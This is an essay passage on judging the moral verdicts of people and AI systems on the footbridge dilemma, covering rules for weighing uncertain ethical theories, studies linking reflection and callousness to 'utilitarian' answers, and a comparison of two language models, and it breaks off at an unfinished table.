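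## Weighting several ethical theories by their credibility

Ethical theories disagree about the footbridge case, so a critic who scores judgments only where the theories agree has to leave it out. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest a way to score it. Someone who is unsure which theory is true can give each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and choose by weighting all the theories by their credences. A critic could then call a judge biased for departing systematically from the verdicts this method gives, even where the theories conflict.

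People who build AI systems have further reasons to want a mixture of theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports two of Bogosian's objections to building a moral machine on a single theory. Engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics would find it hard to cooperate on such a machine, and when opinion is widely divided, any single theory is unlikely to be right.

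### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

MacAskill and colleagues think most people should be less certain about ethics than they are, because the subject is hard and well-informed people disagree about it. They add that people are generally overconfident, citing research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

In one example, MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole dose, she will live with 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte gets it, she will live with 100. If Susan splits the dose, each will live with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but each of the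 other options is extremely wrong on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should split the dose.

Their rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, gives that answer. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is

EC(*a*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × CWᵢ(*a*),

where *p*ᵢ is the person's credence in theory *i*, CWᵢ(*a*) is the strength of the reasons for choosing *a* if theory *i* is true, and the sum runs over all the theories. The credences add up to 1. Splitting the dose scores 49 if only Anne counts and 98 if both patients do, so its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5. Each of the other options comes to 50.

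Splitting the dose is the only correct answer under the mixture, although neither of Susan's two views supports it. A critic who calls a judgment biased whenever no credible theory supports it would have to count splitting the dose as a bias. So the two benchmarks can conflict, even though the mixture may look like an extension of the critic's benchmark to harder cases.

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, which people usually handle by weighting each possible result by its probability. This can make sense even if a moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The claim that the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also one or the other, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true. People also can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone who wonders whether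 a chicken is a person, in the sense that would make eating it wrong, may not know whether she is unsure about chickens or about ethics. It would be odd if what she should eat depended on which it was.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that moral uncertainty matters in this way. He thinks people ought to do whatever the true theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. When Susan concludes that she ought to split the dose, she is deciding what to do when she can't tell which of her two views about chimpanzees is true. She doesn't give up either view, although both imply that splitting the dose is wrong.

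The formula doesn't specify whether its credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have, so an auditor has to choose. Suppose a man is certain that the suffering of foreigners hardly matters. If the auditor uses the man's own credences, he passes as long as he is consistent. Consistency is also all that a critic tested in Ben, the parent who contradicted his own stated aim. The man probably fails if the auditor uses the credences he ought to have, but the auditor then has to defend those credences, just as Baron has to defend the premise he uses against Clara.

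### The footbridge under four rules

Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Refraining from pushing the man scores 0 on both. Pushing him scores +4 on utilitarianism, for a net saving of four lives, and −10 on deontology. Then

EC(push) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6.

This is below 0, so the judge should refrain, although she thinks utilitarianism is more likely to be true. If the deontological score is −5 instead,

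EC(push) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−5) = +0.4,

and she should push.

My Favourite Theory is a simpler rule: people follow the theory they find most credible. Under it, the judge should push in both cases. The rule takes no account of how much is at stake on the other theory, and its verdict depends on how people count theories. Suppose the judge learns that utilitarianism comes in two versions, which agree about the footbridge. If she gives each a credence of 0.3, deontology becomes her favourite at 0.4 and she should refrain, even though the expected choiceworthiness of each option would stay the same.

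Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, reply that two versions count as one theory if a person is certain she will never face a choice where they differ. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes things worse. Someone might be almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but unsure how much more. If she splits her credence among 98 versions of that view at 1% each and gives 2% to utilitarianism, she has to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions oppose it.

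Another approach, variance normalisation, gives the theories equal influence before weighting. The judge rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, then takes the weighted average. With only two options, this makes the gap between pushing and refraining equally large on both theories, so the judge always follows the more credible theory, whether the deontological score began as −10 or −5.

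With more options, stakes begin to matter, but an option the judge would never choose can also change her answer. Suppose she could also refrain and ignore a call for help from 16 other people, who would then die. This scores −16 on utilitarianism and, if her version of deontology includes no duty to answer such calls, 0 on deontology. The new option stretches the utilitarian scale, so the gap between pushing and refraining shrinks to about 0.46 on utilitarianism, compared with about 2.12 on deontology. Weighted by her credence in each theory, the gaps are 0.28 in favor of pushing and 0.85 in favor of refraining, so she should now refrain. MacAskill and colleagues, who use this method when theories have no common scale, accept that their account can lead to preferences that are not transitive from one choice to another.

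In a moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom developed with Ord, the judge imagines giving each theory delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Sixty utilitarians would outvote 40 deontologists on the footbridge case. But the delegates can bargain across issues, so the deontologists might win this vote by giving way on something that matters less to them, such as how much to give to charity. To keep the majority from winning every vote, Bostrom suggested that delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes.

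| Rule | Deontological score of −10 | Deontological score of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Refrain | Push |
| My Favourite Theory | Push | Push |
| Variance normalisation, two options | Push | Push |
| Moral parliament, one vote without bargaining | Push | Push |

### A common unit

Deontology doesn't determine whether pushing should score −10 or −5. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number leaves the theory unchanged, just as measuring a table in inches rather than feet doesn't change its length. Within deontology, both scores mean only that pushing is worse than refraining.

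The number matters only when the judge compares it with the utilitarian score. With her credences, the verdict changes at −6. One unit on the utilitarian scale is one life, so she has to decide whether killing the man would be worse if deontology is true than six deaths would be if utilitarianism is true. It is hard to say what would count as evidence for either answer.

Susan's comparison was easier because both of her views add up welfare and differ only about whose welfare counts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and they use variance normalisation when the comparisons are not. Normalising the scores is a decision to give the theories equal influence, and someone could reasonably decide otherwise. It doesn't show how much is at stake on each theory.

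An auditor who says the judge was wrong to push is therefore relying on an exchange rate between theories as well as on credences. Her claim is fairly secure if every exchange rate she finds plausible puts the deontological score below −6. If her plausible range runs from −5 to −10, she has no definite verdict to compare the judge's decision with.

### Two audits from the same mixture

An auditor can use the mixture to score individual verdicts. With the deontological score at −10, every recommendation to push counts as an error. She can also check whether the judge's uncertainty matches the credences, by putting the same case to it many times and counting how often it recommends pushing, or by asking how confident it is that pushing is right. Since the mixture gives a credence of 0.6 to the theory on which pushing is right, a matching judge would recommend pushing 60% of the time, or report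 60% confidence.

Suppose she puts the footbridge case to two AI judges 100 times each. The first recommends refraining every time, so it passes the test of verdicts but fails the test of spread. The second recommends pushing 60 times and refraining 40 times, which matches the credences exactly but gives the wrong verdict 60 times.

The spread test has the advantage of needing no exchange rate. Changing the deontological score from −10 to −5 changes the correct verdict but not the 60% target. However, a judge that matches its answers to its credences gives poor advice. It would agree with the true theory only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always recommended pushing. It would also give opposite advice to people in identical situations. The test makes more sense for a system meant to represent the range of opinion in a group.

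Asking the judge to state its confidence avoids this problem. A judge that always recommends refraining but reports that pushing is probably right would pass both tests. Similarly, a doctor can advise against a drug that would probably work if the drug kills the patients it doesn't help. A judge that refrains because it is certain of deontology gives the same verdicts but reports the wrong confidence. An auditor who checked only verdicts might not notice the difference until she tried a case with lower stakes.

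Researchers have begun to build systems that give a distribution over theories instead of a single verdict. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to divide each case among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, with shares that add up to 1. They used 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 narrower theories such as rule utilitarianism and the ethics of care. The cases came from accounts posted in online forums, and the researchers had the language model DeepSeek write more when a theory had too few. They report 88.89% accuracy.

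A share of 0.7 for deontology means that deontological reasoning largely explains the decision in that case. It isn't a credence, so it doesn't mean that deontology is 70% likely to be true. Someone certain of utilitarianism could agree that a friend kept a promise for deontological reasons. The classifier might help an auditor see what kind of reasoning a judge uses, but she can't use it to determine how much weight each theory deserves.

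### When the credences depend on the situation

The formula uses the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an artificial agent should adjust its credences to its circumstances. For instance, it should give less weight to consequentialist scores when it has too little time or computing power to predict consequences well.

They show that this can break the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either the left room, which holds insulin that many diabetics may need, or the right room, which holds an unconscious patient. The robot's designers divide their credence between two theories that both favour the left room. They have a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, on which the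 left room scores 1 and the right room 0, and 0.4 in a two-level theory like Hare's, on which the left room scores 4 and the right room 3.

But the robot is bad at predicting consequences, so Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of every score that depends on a prediction to a tenth. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room keeps its full weight, because it comes from a simple rule about saving lives. They then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, but for the right room, they are about 0.13 and 0.87. So

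EC(left) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

EC(right) ≈ 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61,

and the robot goes to the right room, against both theories.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a serious problem and that aggregation methods need to account for context.

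But the result depends on where we set the zero point of each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the left room is still better by 1 on that theory, but the expected scores become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. Moving a theory's zero point in this way never changes the verdict when the credences are the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil's example therefore requires people to compare absolute levels between theories, which is even harder than comparing differences.

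Bad predictions are also a doubtful reason to trust utilitarianism less. A utilitarian who doubted the robot's forecast about the blockade would lower the *score* for saving the insulin, without needing to change any credences. If the scores already reflect that doubt and both theories still favour the left room, the robot seems to gain nothing by going right.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) have people rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning numerical credences. They developed a planning method for decisions that unfold over several steps and tested it on the story of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes hers, he has a 75% chance, but there is a 25% chance that Carla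 will die. For each possible outcome, the method checks whether another choice would foreseeably have been less likely to violate one of the theories. It then picks the course of action least likely to lead to such an outcome.

Ranking theories removes the need for an exchange rate, but it also rules out trade-offs. Under a strict ranking, the first theory prevails in every conflict with the second, even when the choice matters little according to the first and a great deal according to the second. Kolker and colleagues contrast their approach with Ecoffet and Lehman's, which is closer to a moral parliament. Ecoffet and Lehman keep the credences and give the theories a limited budget of votes to use as the agent acts.

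### Whose credences

Small changes in the credences can reverse the verdict. With a deontological score of −10, the footbridge judge should push if her credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.71. With a score of −5, the threshold drops to about 0.56.

An auditor could base her credences on expert opinion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, and respondents could choose more than one. With these figures as credences, virtue ethics would get the most weight, but it has no obvious score for pushing the man. If she left it out, the other two would have nearly equal weight, and refraining would score higher whether the deontological score was −10 or −5.

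But "consequentialism" in the survey includes rule-consequentialism, on which pushing the man may be wrong. Only about 22% of the philosophers surveyed would push him, while 56% would not. An auditor would get different weights from the theories philosophers accept than from their verdicts on cases. Philosophers also share much of their training, and the order of the cases affects their judgments too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from their numbers.

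Szabo and Modgil instead treat a credence as the share of people in a society who endorse a theory. This has democratic appeal, particularly for a system that makes decisions for the public. But a theory that 60% of people hold is not therefore 60% likely to be true. In a society where most people thought slavery permissible, an auditor who used these shares as credences might have to call a judge biased for condemning it.

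Weights based on public opinion may also depend on which public is asked. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave language models 37 considerations from philosophy and psychology to draw on when judging dilemmas in six languages, and found that the most helpful ones differed systematically between cultures. The models had to work out what a described character would decide, so the study didn't measure how many people in each culture hold a theory, but it gives some reason to doubt that one set of weights would suit users everywhere.

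Developers may know best what a system is for, but if they set the credences, they also set the standard for judging their own product. A developer whose model always recommends pushing could make it pass without retraining it, by raising the credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.72. An outside auditor could prevent this by fixing the credences before the test, and could report the results under several sets of credences to show how much the choice matters.

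### Small credences and very large stakes

A theory can dominate the mixture even if almost nobody believes it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot in a burning building. The robot can see one collapsed person in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot can reach only one room in time. It has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a strict form of deontology that requires it to save a person in immediate danger.

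| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in the theory that favours going left. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and argue that it defeats the purpose of including several theories, because one theory determines the choice by itself. If a theory made killing infinitely bad, any credence above zero would be enough for that theory to determine the choice.

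They don't think scores like these can simply be normalised away, because some theories include very high stakes. International law, for example, forbids torture whatever the consequences. One of their proposals is to rank options by their weighted median score, and they prove that this method is never fanatical. With only two theories, though, the median is just the score on whichever theory has more than half the credence. In the footbridge case, it would rank pushing first, as My Favourite Theory does, even if the deontological score were −10,000.

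Their other proposal, a trimmed mean, drops the most extreme scores at each end before averaging. If the robot drops a tenth of the total credence from each end, it ignores the 1% theory and goes left. With the same trimming, the footbridge judge still gives deontology substantial weight and refrains from pushing, which averages −1.25. This seems a better compromise, but the cut-off is arbitrary. A judge would ignore a 9% chance that an act is a grave wrong but not an 11% chance.

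A defender of expected choiceworthiness can reply that unlikely theories should sometimes determine the answer. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that an act is as bad as murder has a good reason to avoid it. Nor is the problem peculiar to ethics, since tiny chances of enormous losses also complicate ordinary decisions under uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because if a theory with a credence of 0.01 can determine the correct answer, her charge of bias depends on an estimate nobody can make precisely.

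### Uncertainty about the rule

An auditor may also be unsure whether to use expected choiceworthiness, My Favourite Theory or a parliament. She could give each rule a credence and combine them, but then she would need a rule for combining rules, and could be unsure about that too.

Sometimes she can stop because another step would make no difference. With a deontological score of −5, all four rules in the footbridge example favour pushing if the parliament votes without bargaining, so she doesn't have to choose between them. She does have to choose if the score is −10, because the rules then disagree.

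She could also say that the regress has to end somewhere, and that some rule for handling uncertainty is correct even if no one is certain of it. People rely on such a rule to weigh ordinary risks without first proving it. Weatherson can then ask why the regress shouldn't end one step earlier, with the true ethical theory, which is also correct even if no one is certain of it. MacAskill and colleagues can answer that telling Susan to follow the true theory doesn't help her decide, since she doesn't know whether it requires her to give the drug to Anne or to Charlotte. Expected choiceworthiness gives her an answer she can work out from her beliefs, provided she can put her theories on a common scale.

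## Whether the answers of more reflective people show what is right

An auditor who can't decide how much credence each ethical theory deserves could look at how people with good judgment answer. An answer seems more likely to be right if people who understand the problem well tend to give it and people who understand it poorly don't. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have used this reasoning to defend the standard answers to several reasoning puzzles. This reasoning also seems to favour utilitarians, because people who think more reflectively are somewhat more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

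### Understanding and acceptance

Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, take their principle from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who proposed in 1974 that the better people understand a sound rule, the more readily they accept it. Researchers can test a rule by explaining the arguments about it and seeing whether people become more willing to accept it. They can also check whether people with greater ability, or those who like to think things through, accept the rule more often than others do.

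The Linda problem does well on the second kind of test. In one of Stanovich and West's studies, 121 of 150 people rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". They had scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college entrance test, than the 29 who avoided the mistake. This helps answer the objection that people sensibly took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". If that were the more intelligent reading, people with higher scores should have adopted it more often, but they seem to have adopted it less often. When people saw both versions of the disease problem, those who gave consistent answers had higher cognitive ability than those whose answers changed with the wording.

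The argument relies on the well-established finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If researchers have the right answer to a puzzle, people who do well on other tests should give that answer more often. If those people prefer a different answer, the researchers may be marking the puzzle wrongly. But according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence correlates only modestly, at about 0.20 to 0.35, with performance on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so plenty of intelligent people still get them wrong.

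The principle can also count against an accepted rule. Slovic and Tversky applied it to an axiom of utility theory that requires people to ignore any outcome that would be the same whichever option they chose. Their subjects found the argument against the axiom at least as convincing as the argument for it, and did not tend to change their choices to fit the axiom.

Answers to a puzzle about medical testing fit the principle less well. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is he to have the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be about 1 true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. But people who answered "over 90%" had higher cognitive ability than those who answered "under 10%", and explaining the standard answer did little to persuade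 people.

Stanovich and West suggest that the standard answer may be the wrong norm for this puzzle, and note that scholars have long argued about such puzzles. But the calculation seems correct if the person really was chosen at random. More able people seem to have preferred the wrong answer here, and we can tell only because we can work out the right one. In the Linda problem too, we can prove the conjunction rule, and the SAT scores are only supporting evidence. Hardman (2000), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objects that there is little evidence that the principle can help to choose between rival normative theories.

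### What the argument needs in ethics

Nobody has a comparable proof about the footbridge case, so the opinions of reflective people would have to count for much more. They can do so only if the abilities that help people with probability also help them with ethics, and if nothing explains reflective people's agreement better than their being right.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and then learns that reflective people give more "utilitarian" answers. If she thinks this result was 90% likely if utilitarianism is right and 10% likely if it is wrong, her credence should rise to about 0.79. But if she puts the second figure at 70%, because reflective people have other reasons for giving those answers, her credence should rise only to about 0.36.

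The psychologist Joshua Greene gives a reason to think that reflection improves moral judgment. On his dual-process model, people who reject a sacrifice are usually following a quick emotional reaction, and people who approve of it are usually reasoning deliberately. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, sets out Greene's argument that quick reactions are reliable only if evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error. On this argument, quick reactions to runaway trolley cases may be unreliable, because few people have any experience with them.

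Greene also points to a variant in which a switch drops a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. Most people approve of using the switch, although the man's body stops the trolley just as it does in the footbridge case. This suggests that people are bothered by the footbridge case largely because of the physical push, which neither utilitarians nor deontologists think matters in itself.

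The philosopher Micah Lott objects that the psychological origin of a judgment doesn't determine whether it is justified. People's aversion to incest probably evolved because inbreeding harms children, but someone could reflect on a case involving birth control and still conclude that incest is wrong. Lott is right that Greene has not refuted the footbridge judgment, but Greene has given people a reason to trust it less unless they can defend it. A deontologist who consistently opposes using people as a means could defend it by condemning the trapdoor as well.

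### Reflective people and sacrificial dilemmas

*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) gave 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a crying baby, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. Bartels scored the answers from 0 for a firm refusal to 1 for firm approval. The average was 0.45 when six people would otherwise die, 0.54 when 20 would die, and 0.37 when six would die and he described the victim's suffering vividly.

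Students who preferred deliberation to intuition gave more "utilitarian" answers (correlation 0.39), while those who agreed more strongly with rules against harming people gave fewer (correlation −0.32). So some refusals to give "utilitarian" answers seem to reflect principles as well as gut feelings. Moore and colleagues (2008) also linked "utilitarian" answers to working memory.

Many later researchers used the cognitive reflection test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 2 nurses take 2 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 2 patients, how long would 200 nurses take for 200 patients? The answer is 2 minutes, but many people think of 200. Paxton, Ungar and Greene found in 2012 that people who did better on this test gave more "utilitarian" answers.

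One worry is that good reasoners may favor sacrificing some people to save more only because they feel less horror at harming someone, as people with psychopathic traits seem to. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) tried to separate this explanation from the effect of reasoning itself. They ran eight studies with 4,204 participants and measured reasoning with questionnaires, tasks and brain anatomy. Better or more deliberate reasoners were more likely to prefer the sacrifice that saved more people, but reasoning was unrelated to concern about causing harm.

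Patil and colleagues used a method called process dissociation in several of these studies. Simpson also used it, and extended it to cases in which people would have to sacrifice themselves. Most dilemma studies only cover sacrificing somebody else, but a utilitarian should be equally willing to sacrifice herself.

In one of Simpson's pairs of cases, a driver can avoid hitting people only by steering off a cliff to certain death. In the first version, five people are on the road. In the second, only one person is, and that person is older than the driver. A participant's score is the share of cases like the first in which she condemns the selfish choice, minus the share of cases like the second in which she condemns it. If she condemns it in 8 out of 10 of the first kind and 5 out of 10 of the second, she scores 0.3. Simpson scored harm to others similarly, using pairs such as torturing someone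 to find lethal bombs and torturing someone to find paint bombs.

Among 168 students, scores on the cognitive reflection test correlated at 0.21 with the self-sacrifice score and at 0.23 with the score for harming others. Among 268 online participants, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20. These correlations are small, and carelessness might explain part of them, since someone who answers at random will score about zero on the dilemmas and do badly on the reflection test. Simpson reduced this problem by excluding people who failed attention checks.

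A correlation also does not show whether reflection changes people's minds. Simpson told some of the online participants to rely on reason and others to rely on emotion. The average score for harming others was 0.31 with reason and 0.28 with emotion, and the self-sacrifice scores were 0.29 and 0.25. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. He reports that telling people to rely on reason did raise both scores in a larger study. He also cites two meta-analyses, each of more than 50 studies, in which encouraging deliberation tended to increase "utilitarian" answers or encouraging intuition tended to reduce them.

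Patil and colleagues describe the evidence from such manipulations as inconsistent. In three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reflecting on reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection mainly helps people overcome their attachment to rules.

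The timing of people's answers doesn't clearly support Greene's model either. Bago and De Neys found in 2019 that people often give the "utilitarian" answer as their first intuition, so they don't always need to reason their way to it. Baron and Gürçay's 2017 meta-analysis of response times also did not confirm that people reach "utilitarian" answers by slowly correcting a quick refusal. People may take longer because they are torn between two answers, whichever one they finally give.

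### Permitting a sacrifice and requiring it

Most of these studies ask whether the sacrifice is acceptable. But utilitarians think that a sacrifice that does the most good is required, or at least the best thing to do. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that reflective people seem to agree only that it is permissible. In two studies by Royzman and colleagues, people who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to think the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but no more likely to think it required (−0.03 and −0.13).

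If the answers of reflective people show what is right, these results support a morality that leaves people free to choose. A utilitarian can't cite reflective people's approval as evidence and ignore their view that refusing is also fine. Reflective people also tend to be less critical of someone who keeps his fortune instead of giving most of it to charity, although many utilitarians would criticise him.

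Gouiran and Cova suggest that reflective people are more lenient in general. To test this, they wrote stories about minor wrongdoing with nothing to weigh against the offence. In two further studies with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people judged such offences less harshly, and this leniency statistically explained at least part of the link between reflection and "utilitarian" answers. People who are lenient in general will also condemn fewer sacrifices, even if they care no more than others about the number of lives saved.

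But leniency doesn't easily explain Simpson's results. A lenient person would be less likely to condemn the driver in either version of the cliff case, which would tend to shrink the gap between the versions. Reflective people instead showed a larger gap.

Skill or ease with numbers may also explain why more reflective people give more "utilitarian" answers. Simpson notes that the mathematical questions in tests of reflection are specifically linked to these answers, but the verbal and logical questions are not. He thinks this makes sense, since utilitarianism involves adding up happiness and suffering. But people who like arithmetic may be drawn to a theory that uses it whether or not the theory is true. If reflection gave people moral insight, we would expect verbal and logical reflection to have a similar effect.

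Reflective people may also have had similar educations. Bartels and Simpson recruited mainly undergraduates and online workers, so their results can't show what reflective people in other cultures would think. Even careful thinkers may share the assumptions of their time, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery.

### Philosophers who have thought about it for years

If reflection leads people to the right answer, the judgments of professional philosophers should be some of the best evidence of what is right. But philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is true, and in the PhilPapers survey far more of them opposed pushing the man off the footbridge than favored it. If their answers are treated as expert testimony, they are evidence against pushing him.

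The answers of more reflective people have weaknesses too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' answers no less than those of other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions, or among those encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case. Long training therefore doesn't seem to remove influences that the philosophers themselves would call irrelevant.

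Intelligence may not help people judge arguments fairly when they already have a view. Stanovich (2013) reports that myside bias, the tendency to look for and favour arguments for one's own side, has very little relation to intelligence. Clever people who begin with different intuitions about the footbridge case could therefore spend years finding better arguments for their own views without getting closer to agreement.

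A utilitarian might say that the philosophers who refuse to push are protecting an intuition, while a deontologist might say that those who would push are protecting a theory, and both could be right. Deciding which group has reflected better requires assessing their arguments, and counting reflective people was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### A chatbot that reasons before it answers

Language models offer another comparison between quick and more deliberate answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini. The second works through a problem before it answers. They put the switch and footbridge cases to each model 1,000 times and asked for "yes" or "no" and the number of people who would die.

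| Model and case | Yes | No | Other reply | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

The refusals to answer probably came from restrictions on violent content. Without them, o1-mini approved of pushing the man in about 60% of its answers, while GPT-4o never did.

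This looks like the pattern in people, but it is weak evidence that reasoning leads to utilitarian answers, and even weaker evidence that those answers are right. A thousand replies from one model show how that model tends to answer one prompt, so they can't be counted as a thousand independent opinions. The two models may also differ in their training, not just in how much they reason. Pfeffer and colleagues ask whether logically stronger models favour utilitarian arithmetic because rights are harder to operationalise, and whether developers' own ethical views influenced the results. Either explanation could be true even if the stronger model understands ethics no better.

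They used only one wording for each case and didn't test other companies' models. They also warn that a model's moral answers can change greatly between versions, so these results from 2024 models may not apply to current ones.

### Results that would be more convincing

A fairer test would give the same people the best arguments on both sides, written by philosophers who accept them. For the footbridge case, they might read Greene on the trapdoor and Quinn on a person's authority over his own body. The researchers would check that participants could restate each argument in a way its defenders would accept, then ask them whether pushing the man is forbidden, optional or required.

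If the people who understood both arguments best moved towards the same answer, wherever they had started, that would be some evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if the same thing happened in several cultures, if people gave the same answer months later with the cases in a different order, and if verbal and logical reasoning predicted the change as well as arithmetic did. The researchers would also have to say beforehand what result would count against the norm. Otherwise they could accept able people's answers when it suited them, as in the Linda problem, and question those answers when it didn't, as in the medical testing puzzle.

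Researchers could also check whether people who score higher on their measure of reflection make better moral judgments in cases where the theories agree. Stanovich and West's result for the disease problem is encouraging, but someone can answer that problem consistently and still be wrong about the footbridge case.

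## Whether "utilitarian" answers express concern for the greater good

Reflective people and callous people are both somewhat more likely than others to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Someone might approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track because she cares about the five, or because killing a stranger doesn't trouble her much, and a psychologist who records only her answer can't tell which. Psychologists who score refusals as errors have often assumed that people who approve are thinking about everyone's welfare.

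### Callous people and sacrificial dilemmas

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas, including the switch, the footbridge and the crying baby. In another, a submarine has too little oxygen for its crew of six, and the captain can save the rest only by shooting an injured sailor. For each dilemma, the students said whether they would make the sacrifice, on a scale from firm no (−2) to firm yes (+2).

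The students also filled in three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathic traits such as callousness and thrill-seeking, with statements like "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude, and the third measured how meaningless the students found life. Students who scored higher on any of the three tended to give more "utilitarian" answers, with correlations of 0.38 for psychopathy, 0.35 for Machiavellianism and 0.21 for meaninglessness. The first two correlations barely weakened when Bartels and Pizarro controlled for gender and for the students' wish to make a good impression.

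If the "utilitarian" answer is correct, the students least prone to moral error were also more callous and manipulative. Bartels and Pizarro think this should make psychologists wary of the usual practice of scoring that answer as correct. They don't claim to have refuted utilitarianism, and they say the character of a theory's supporters can't settle whether it is true. Like Elqayam and Evans, they would prefer psychologists to explain moral judgments without grading them.

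In *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, the philosopher Tyler Paytas (2014) doubts that the students were callous in any strong sense, noting that a "high" psychopathy score meant only that a student was in the top third of this sample. Even that group's average answer was about 0.3, barely on the "yes" side. A correlation of 0.38 also leaves about 86% of the variation in answers unexplained, so it can't show that most people who approve are callous.

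Paytas also points out that in nine of the 14 dilemmas, the sacrifice would save the participant's own life. The correlation with psychopathy averages 0.27 across those nine and 0.15 across the other five. For Machiavellianism, the averages are 0.27 and 0.09. One would expect this if some students were thinking mainly of themselves. But three of the other five dilemmas involve only flipping a switch, which may bother people less than shooting or smothering someone, so self-interest isn't the only possible explanation.

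His last complaint is that the students said what they *would* do, and someone may think that pushing the man is right but doubt that she could do it. Later studies with questions about what people *should* do usually found the link with psychopathy again, so the wording can't account for all of the link.

### Whether people who approve care more about strangers

If people approve of sacrifices out of equal concern for everyone, they should be at least a little more willing than others to help distant strangers. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested this in four online studies of Americans. A positive correlation in the table means that people who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher on the other measure.

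| Study | Participants | Other measure | Correlation with approving of sacrifices |
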